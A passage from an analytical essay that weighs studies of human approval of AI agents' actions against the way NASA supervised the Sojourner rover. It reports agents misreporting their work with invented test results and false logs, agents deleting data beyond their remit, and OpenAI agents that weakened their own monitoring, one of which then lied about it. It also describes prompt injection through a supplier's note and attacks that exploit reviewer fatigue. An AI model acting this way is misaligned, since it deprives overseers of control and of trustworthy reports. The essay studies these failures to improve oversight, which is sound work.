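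Fatigue alone does not produce this result, although Turan describes it as a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue. Even the most tired reviewer in the simulation catches one dangerous action in five, so if the guard chose actions at random, sending more of them would always catch more danger on average. Sending fewer helps only because the guard's scores are accurate enough that the actions it leaves out are mostly safe. In practice, this supports removing only the requests that are almost certainly harmless.

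Deciding which those are is hard. To avoid missing any dangerous action in this set, the guard had to send nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer as well. Turan also had an AI model label the actions while playing three different reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

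An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulates someone who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25 reviews. If the guard sends 88 percent of harmless actions for review, 50 of them produce 44 reviews, 19 more than the reviewer can handle, and the malicious action gets through about 40 percent of the time. If the guard sends only 26 percent, the reviewer begins to tire after about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the attack succeeds roughly 80 percent of the time against either guard. Turan seems to assume that the guard always sends the malicious action for review, which a more permissive guard is less likely to do.

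A limit on careful reviews also changes the interval calculation. Suppose that one person can do 25 careful checks a day, which is Turan's middle value with a night's rest added, and that an agent takes 2,000 steps a day. Checking every 71 steps requires 28 checks a day, which is nearly manageable. Ten such agents would require more than 280, so a person limited to 25 could check each agent only once every 800 steps. At an error rate of 1 in 100 steps, most of the work in each 800-step block would follow an error. With its other inputs unchanged, the simple formula would give 800 steps as the best interval only if the agents made an error about once in 13,000 steps.

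## Experiments on people approving AI agents' actions

Spacing approvals well is of little use if the reviewer doesn't notice bad actions. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how often people notice them. The results matter for most of the agent systems that Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, because 15 of the 21 ask the user to approve actions while the agent works.

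### Permission rules that users wrote in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people without a software background could keep an agent within bounds by setting rules beforehand. In August 2026, 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks, which involved email and a trip to the airport, required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

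Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Per-action approval:** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** an AI model let eight of the required actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones.
- **Written rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

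| Design | People | Requests per person | Unwanted requests approved | Unwanted actions blocked | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer requests for unwanted actions, 5.7 each on average instead of 7, but approved two thirds of them. The assistant carried out 148 unwanted actions in this group. People had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

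Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The rule-writers' high approval rate could partly reflect which requests they saw, since anyone who chose "never" got no request to refuse. That can't explain the whole difference, because when every unwanted action is counted, including those the rules settled automatically, the assistant carried out 60 percent in this group and 40 percent under per-action approval. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from per-action approval was statistically reliable, but the difference from automated review was not. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the randomisation. The gap was slightly larger among participants who joined before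 then, though only 16 of them had written rules.

"Unwanted" here means that the task did not require the action. This is a strict standard: it counts a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight as unwanted, though nearly everyone approved the call and it is hard to call that a mistake. Excluding that call, rule-writers still approved 61 percent of the unwanted requests they saw, compared with 32 percent under per-action approval. Some rule-writers also contradicted judgments they had made about example actions before the simulated day. Their "ask" rules brought up 56 unwanted actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

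Yan's experiment cannot establish why. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" felt that the request itself was the safeguard. Haste is unlikely to be the reason, because rule-writers spent about nine seconds on each request and the per-action group about eight. Fatigue does not fit either, since the group with the most requests blocked the most unwanted actions. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is a poor test of whether fewer requests would help over a full working day.

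Sojourner's hazard mask was also a set of permissions written in advance, but it had no setting like "ask". The closest option was to abandon the drive, which left the next decision to people but usually meant waiting until the next sol. In Yan's simulation an answer took a few seconds, so participants had little reason to decide anything early. The rover's operators set the mask for a particular drive over ground they had seen in pictures, while Yan's participants wrote rules for a day they knew almost nothing about. Their "never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions, but also 11 that the tasks required.

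These results give some support to the rover team's practice of settling permissions beforehand, but also some reason to doubt that ordinary users would do the same with similar controls. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions and no required ones, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. However, the participants were present throughout, whereas an agent working overnight under an "ask" rule would have to stop until morning. People who had lost a night's work that way might write firmer or looser rules.

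### Showing reviewers what a workflow adds up to

Per-action approval can also fail because a series of permitted actions can have a forbidden result. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

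In November 2026, they reported an experiment on how to show reviewers such a history. Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each of four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Display | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
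| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The user's original instructions and every earlier event as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

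The consequence display for the invoices stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and that the auditor would receive it if it was sent. The reviewer had to judge whether that was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the display that combined the same facts. After adjustment, the second difference was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. This is reasonable evidence that reviewers need the history, but weaker evidence for this particular way of summarising it.

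The summary did not help with the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Thirty decisions are too few to rule out a benefit, but these were the cases where reviewers most needed help connecting the steps.

Every summary in this experiment was correct. In real use, software would have to write the summaries, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other six. The researchers also tried it as an automatic gate, which blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone. Two small open-weight models proposed unsafe actions in 58 and 64 of 120 runs. With the gate on, the models carried out such actions in 6 and 7 runs. The gate prevented four legitimate tasks per model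 from finishing.

The gate seems to have done better than the reviewers, but they judged different cases, so the rates are not strictly comparable. The gate also depended on complete records. When the researchers withheld some of them, the monitor caught fewer violations, and blocking every uncertain action let only 77 percent of legitimate runs finish.

Sojourner's operators could more easily see how commands fitted together, because they wrote a whole sequence at once and could follow the route in a stereo scene. Hossain and colleagues' results support reviewing the sequence as a whole and basing that review on records of what the machine did, since the monitor ignored the agent's own account. But approving a plan beforehand would not have caught the invoice problem, because the agent read the supplier's note only after it had started work.

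### Approving the plan or approving each step

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, compared user involvement in an agent's plan with user involvement in each step. The agent wrote a complete plan, then carried it out one step at a time. They analysed results from 248 participants recruited online, who worked through six simulated tasks such as repaying a credit card, booking a flight and setting an alarm. Some participants could edit the plan, some could accept, correct or replace each action before the agent took it, and others could do both or neither.

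The averages were close together, with no significant difference between the four groups. The individual tasks are more informative.

| Task | Correct with no involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
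| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Plan review and step review caught different mistakes, and neither caught many. In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed an exchange. Only people who could edit the plan ever fixed this, and they did so only sometimes. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only people who reviewed the steps could correct it.

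Participants' edits also lowered the average quality of each of the three correct plans and led to significantly more failures in the alarm task. Participants were poor at telling which plans needed work. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each of the three flawed ones.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail, because the experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The rigid plan format also made it easy for people to introduce errors. Even so, harmful edits may matter more as agents improve, because more of the plans people review will be better left alone.

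The participants in He and colleagues' experiment had no extra evidence and no simulator, unlike the JPL engineers who checked Claude's route for Perseverance. The experiment therefore supports the rover practice of simulating a plan before approving it, and gives little reason to think that a screen with only approve and edit options would work as well.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for planning. Its 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but these arrangements did not as clearly help people stop the problematic actions that did occur. Intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

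The two experiments conflict on whether involving people in the plan improves the outcome, but they used different models, settings and measures. He and colleagues counted correctly completed tasks, while Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions. An agent can avoid harmful actions and still fail at a task such as setting an alarm. Both results cast doubt on whether a plan helps people catch trouble later. Similarly, approving a rover's route did not replace the automatic stops during the drive.

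People can also approve a stretch of work instead of a whole plan or a single step. Zhou and colleagues compared checks at selected points during a task with one check at the end. They found that the intermediate checks saved time overall, and that each check took 38 percent less time when people had to judge only the latest stretch of work. The daily correction of Sojourner's position gave its operators a similar advantage.

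Zhou and colleagues did not include a group that approved every step, so their test cannot show how much of the benefit of approving every action remains with only the selected checks. The test does show that people can misjudge where checks belong. Participants expected shopping to need few checks because it seemed easy, but the agent's success rate per step was lowest there.

### Errors that raise no alarm

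In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues reported an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the defects that made a check fail, but they often overlooked the others and remained confident that the work was sound.

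Many of them had tried to review the code. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Their approvals would look the same in a record as those of reviewers who had examined the right thing.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results support Curiosity's practice of stopping at limits set just above what a drive should need, because such a stop makes a hidden error visible. A similar limit on an AI agent would give its supervisor a definite reason to check the agent, but it would not reveal a defect that stayed within the limit.

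Reviewers may also rely on a report that is false. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked a web agent to order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Zhou and colleagues watched people use commercial agents and describe such mismatches as the most frequent error in those sessions. In one case, the agent's activity list gave 4 July as the date it had clicked, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

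This strongly supports independent observation, since the browser and the screenshots served the same purpose as the lander's pictures of Sojourner. But the evidence only helps if the reviewer looks at it. The rover's operators had to look at the pictures to write the next day's commands, whereas the person who ordered the pizza could accept the log without checking the browser or the screenshots.

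A better summary does not reliably make people more accurate at judging an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each, and in the last they tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

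With Hossain and colleagues' consequence display, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly more closely than it did with the log, a better result than the other experiment's display produced. Both experiments were small, so the difference between their results could be due to chance. It could also be because the consequence display stated the effect of one pending action, while the other display covered a whole completed task. Neither experiment tested what people do when a summary is wrong.

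In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs and another eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web agent. Watching the agent live helped them avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. The researchers chose Operator because it avoided such designs more often than the other agents they tested, so some of the improvement was probably due to the agent itself. Sojourner's operators could not watch a drive live, so they did not have to divide their attention in this way.

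### Reviewers with seconds and operators with hours

The experiments tested much quicker approval than the rover team practised. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, Zhou and colleagues' about 15 and Hossain and colleagues' about 20. In the two studies that measured time per request, participants typically spent 8 to 39 seconds on each one. Sojourner's operators had hours to prepare each sequence, and many of them had helped to build the system.

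Most of the participants had no training comparable to that of Sojourner's operators, and none had as much at stake. People might check a request to spend their own money more carefully than one to spend an imaginary person's. Some experience with technology was clearly not enough to prevent errors, though. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants worked on programming tasks, and the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study were employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents. Those 12 still got wrong results in 16 of 31 attempts.

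None of these experiments compared one long, well-prepared review with many short ones. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of checks, but mainly measured how long the task took. The results are good evidence that people miss a lot when they approve actions quickly, but weak evidence about whether a trained person who reviewed an agent's work once a day would miss less.

The experiments also contained far more bad requests than people would see in a normal working day. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 in Yan's if any request that goes beyond the task counts as unsafe. When bad requests are rare, people may stop expecting them, and the trade-offs change even if people stay just as alert.

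Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that people decide as they did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. With the conventional prompt, they would approve between five and six of the unsafe requests and refuse about 83 of the 990 harmless ones. With the consequence display, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones. They would therefore stop three more unsafe actions, but they would also mistakenly refuse 58 more harmless ones and, going by the median times, spend nearly five more hours reading. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers, but few people would accept it for routine edits to files they can restore.

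## Reports from AI agents in everyday use

Agents probably make fewer unsafe requests in everyday work than they did in those experiments, but some still damage their users' files. In April 2026, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.)

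### File damage and the part approval played

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers share code and report software problems. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the reports they included, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 pointed out a flaw without demonstrating harm. The researchers sorted 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

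User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the action. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. Six reports must belong to both groups. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" permits everything in that file, but the prompt does not display its contents.

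These numbers are weak evidence about careless approval. Someone who clicked "yes" to a clearly described deletion would fit neither group, and few people would publish such a story about themselves.

The reports also can't establish how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Automatic approval appears in 28 percent of the reports. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, run it with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. If people used the other products in a similar way, 28 percent is roughly what one would expect even if automatic approval made no difference. The comparison is crude, since the reports cover 13 products and some describe flaws that harmed nobody. Still, the 80 cases are not enough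 to show that automatic approval makes damage more likely.

The reports are more useful as evidence of what happens after an agent makes a mistake. Some loss was permanent in 40 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was reversible. In 68 percent of the cases where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11 percent it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Users who relied on the agent's own report would often have missed the damage.

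Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets people review a command's effects instead of its text. It holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them, lists which files each command changed, and lets the agent return to an earlier state. It can also ask before the agent opens a protected file, because once the agent has read a password, nobody can undo that.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still on hold and the user could have rejected them. No people took part, so the test does not show whether a user would have rejected them.

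On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. YoloFS therefore combines fewer approvals with independent observation, because the file system, rather than the agent, produces the list of changes.

### How practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents at work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions on how they decide, which followed a screening question about whether they had noticed agents asking for permission.

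| Attitude | Request or circumstance | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to grant | The agent works in an isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to grant | The access has clear limits | 81% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69% |
| Less likely to grant | The action does not fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 62% |
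| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 59% |
| Would never grant | Administrator access to the computer | 56% |
| Would never grant | Deleting files | 23% |

Practitioners also consider whether they could undo the action. One interviewee kept backups to recover from mistakes and preferred to delete files personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action can be reversed and how. Users currently have to work this out themselves, although a deletion may be trivial in one folder and permanent in another.

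Forty-eight percent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

The interviews suggest several reasons for approving request after request. One person said reviewing each action would mean clicking something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first, but said the requests all looked alike and "after that, I stopped caring". A third said they had three hours to deliver some work, so they read nothing and tested the result afterwards. Others paid less attention because the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

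These users may not have trusted the agent's judgement, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A tool that learned from the users' past clicks might grant more access because they had been tired or in a hurry.

The study is better evidence of why people stop reading permission requests than of how many do. It relies on self-reports, and the researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. The answers are also not entirely consistent, since 70 percent said they pay close attention to permissions but only 48 percent said they read the requests carefully.

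### How products divide the decisions

Most products combine several kinds of control. Besides approval requests, 16 of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined let users limit what the agent can reach, and 14 accept written rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common sequence for applying such controls, which it calls an approval gate. The software first blocks any action covered by a "deny" rule, then permits any covered by an "allow" rule, and requests a person's approval for the rest.

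Products differ in how much they leave for that last step. Zhong and colleagues compared the standard settings of six coding agents:

| Product | Files inside the project | Files outside it | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, but the user can let a command run outside it |
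| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but the user can let a command run outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |

The file rules in the table apply only to each product's own tools for reading and editing. Agents can often read and edit the same files with shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. This gap contributed to the problem in 77 of the 290 reports. Many products also check the text of shell commands against a list, but a command can have many effects, and an agent can get the same effect with many different commands. For example, a rule that blocks the usual delete command doesn't stop a short Python program from deleting the same file.

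Rules written in ordinary language are weaker still, because the agent has to interpret and apply them itself. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which an agent ignored an instruction. In 28 of them, the software had dropped the instruction from the agent's working context while condensing a long session. Sojourner's standing rules were part of its code, so it could not lose them during a long drive.

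Session-wide permissions reduce the number of prompts, but they can cover far more than the action the user was reviewing. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a single file. Codex requested approval for a short script and offered not to ask again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. Accepting the offer would also have approved later "sed -i" edits to other files.

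Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions accumulate because users keep widening them and the software has no systematic way to narrow them. They cite a July 2025 incident in which a Replit agent deleted a live database. Its settings had given it write access to live systems during a development task. Sojourner's operators, by contrast, limited each sensor override to a particular move.

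### How often users approve and how long agents run

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93 percent. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans.

Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual actions. That may be partly right, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Most permission prompts concern routine commands, so even a perfect reviewer might approve 97 percent of them. Measuring attention requires knowing how many of the requests were bad.

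Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding work and replace one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulated reviewer caught 20 percent when most tired, so that simulation may have overestimated human reviewers.

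Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better than the testers even with the least informative display, probably in part because they met unsafe requests far more often. The testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and they worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk. Some of the decline over a session may be because the people who reached 50 prompts tended to be those who click quickly. Even so, the result suggests that approval fatigue can be severe.

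Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run anything in Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

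Yan's participants, by contrast, mostly chose "ask". This may be because they had not yet faced any prompts, while Claude Code's users had already been interrupted many times. Users who write rules after weeks of prompts may mainly want the prompts to stop.

Most stretches of unattended work are short. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches lasted over 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, but they later shortened somewhat. These figures do not measure how long users would have let the agent continue, because many stretches ended when it completed a small task. The data are also almost a year old.

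Some companies now leave agents alone for much longer. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning. This is close to Sojourner's daily schedule. Anthropic gives no figures on how often the work is acceptable.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with about 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets the growth of automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but what Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said about fatigue and deadlines makes this doubtful. Anthropic's view that the interruptions show users are still watching is more plausible, although users can't interrupt while they are asleep. Only about a third of the interruptions were to supply missing technical information or corrections.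 Others happened because the agent was slow or because the user had enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11 percent. Many of the questions that interrupt an agent's work are therefore about what the user wants, which a standing permission would not answer. Claude assigned these categories itself, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying conversations because of its privacy rules.

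### Software that approves in the user's place

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It divides actions into three groups:

- Claude Code may read and search files without review, along with anything that the user's narrower standing rules allow.
- It may also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse these edits through version control.
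- For everything else, including most shell commands, a separate AI model decides whether the action may go ahead.

Auto mode sets aside the user's very broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest actions bypass the reviewer.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the reviewer to a bad decision. The reviewer also does not receive the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

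If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user to ask, it shuts down. A person therefore steps in only after repeated blocks, much as Curiosity's operators did when a limit had stopped the rover.

In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose which mode to work in, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.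 If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since auto mode makes its models more practical for long tasks, but it has also published less flattering ones. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later, so the test included none that everybody overlooked. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

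The company says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes. The evidence supports using it in place of approvals that people click through out of habit. None of these tests compared it with a reviewer who had time to study a whole plan, as Sojourner's operators did.

### Permission taken more widely than the user meant

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

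Agents can make the same mistake when no rule blocks them. A user interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The access was valid, but the user had meant it only for that task.

A refusal can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or another way to do what they had refused. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

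OpenAI reported a more serious version of this problem in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two agents considered whether to preserve safety monitoring but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them then falsely told its user that it had not weakened the monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

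OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, and two incidents are too few to show how common it is. They do show that an agent can apply an ordinary instruction to something the person who gave it never considered. Sojourner could not do this, because its programmers had fixed the meaning of each command. In one incident, the agent applied an instruction about an earlier search through messages to a later repair job. Someone who checked only whether the original instruction was safe would have had no reason to object to it.

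## Differences between a rover and an AI agent

Sojourner could not interpret an instruction too broadly, and it was easier to govern than an AI agent in other ways too. For the analogy to hold, an agent needs to share only the conditions that made sparse approval work for Sojourner. Sojourner's operators could leave it alone for a day largely because they had written its commands, had pictures that showed where it actually was, and knew that it could not deceive them. An agent's supervisor often has none of these advantages, though good engineering can restore some of them.

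### Writing a plan and judging one

People on Earth wrote Sojourner's commands, whereas an AI agent usually writes its own plan and a person reviews it. Writing a plan makes people consider alternatives, so an operator who chose a waypoint had already studied the ground around it and rejected other routes. A reviewer who receives a finished plan sees only the approach the agent chose, with no sign of any step it left out. In the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues, most people who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones.

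Plans that people write themselves can fail too. People planned the drive that left Spirit permanently stuck, while the engineers who reviewed Claude's route for Perseverance caught a problem in a plan they had not written. Those engineers had pictures that Claude had not seen, so their review drew on more information than the plan did.

A reviewer can also keep part of the author's job by writing down, before the agent proposes anything, the goal, the things the agent must not touch and the test for whether the work succeeded. This is much less work than writing the whole plan, and it gives the reviewer something to compare the proposal with. The consequence display that Hossain and colleagues tested shows the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.

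An agent both writes and carries out its proposal, so the action it takes may differ from the one the reviewer approved. Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient the reviewer saw, and requires a new check if any of them changes.

These measures work best on short tasks. To write useful restrictions for a long task, the person has to foresee what might go wrong, and someone who could foresee all of it would have little need for the agent's plan.

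### Who has the better view

The lander's camera showed operators where Sojourner was, which the rover could not reliably work out for itself. The rover had some information before they did, such as laser readings of the ground just ahead, but it used those to drive its next few centimetres. The operators had the better view for deciding where to send it next.

An AI agent, by contrast, often has more information than its reviewer. By the time a coding agent requests approval, it may have read fifty files and run a dozen tests, while the reviewer has only a one-line description. The reviewer then depends on the agent for the facts needed to evaluate it.

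Independent logs can correct much of this. Hossain and colleagues' recorder captures the calls an agent actually makes, with their inputs and effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. It also tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file from several others, the new file inherits the history of all of them:

history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ history(input 2) ∪ …

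If the agent reads a public price list and a confidential invoice and then writes a report, the report therefore counts as descended from the invoice, even if the agent copied nothing from the invoice. The rule will cause some false alarms, but it prevents a sensitive source from dropping out of the record unnoticed.

A reviewer who can't follow a long script can get another outside view by running it on a copy of the data and looking at what changed. People who supervise software can be better off here than JPL was, because they can copy a database exactly, which JPL couldn't do with the ground around the lander. They can also record every action, while the lander took at most one series of pictures of the moving rover per sol.

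Sojourner could not alter the lander's pictures, but AI agents can often alter their logs. Hossain and colleagues assume that an attacker may control what the agent reads but cannot change what their recorder has stored. In a real system, someone has to ensure this, for example by keeping the log on a computer the agent cannot reach. Two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring, which is a good reason to check that the log is protected.

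### A list of commands and a programming language

Sojourner had a few dozen commands, most of which took only a few values. An operator could read a waypoint command, with its coordinates and time limit, and tell roughly where the rover might end up. A coding agent can write any program, and a reviewer often cannot tell what a long script will do by reading it.

Yet Sojourner's commands were more open-ended than this suggests. NASA's command dictionary includes Call Function, which ran code at whatever memory address the operator specified, and Patch Memory, which prepared replacements for parts of the rover's software. Output sent a raw value straight to a hardware port. With these commands, operators could have made the rover do almost anything its hardware allowed.

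Such commands were tolerable because trained people on Earth decided when to use them, and the rover could not decide to patch itself. An agent with command-line access both chooses and runs its commands, so it needs a restricted list of them more than Sojourner did.

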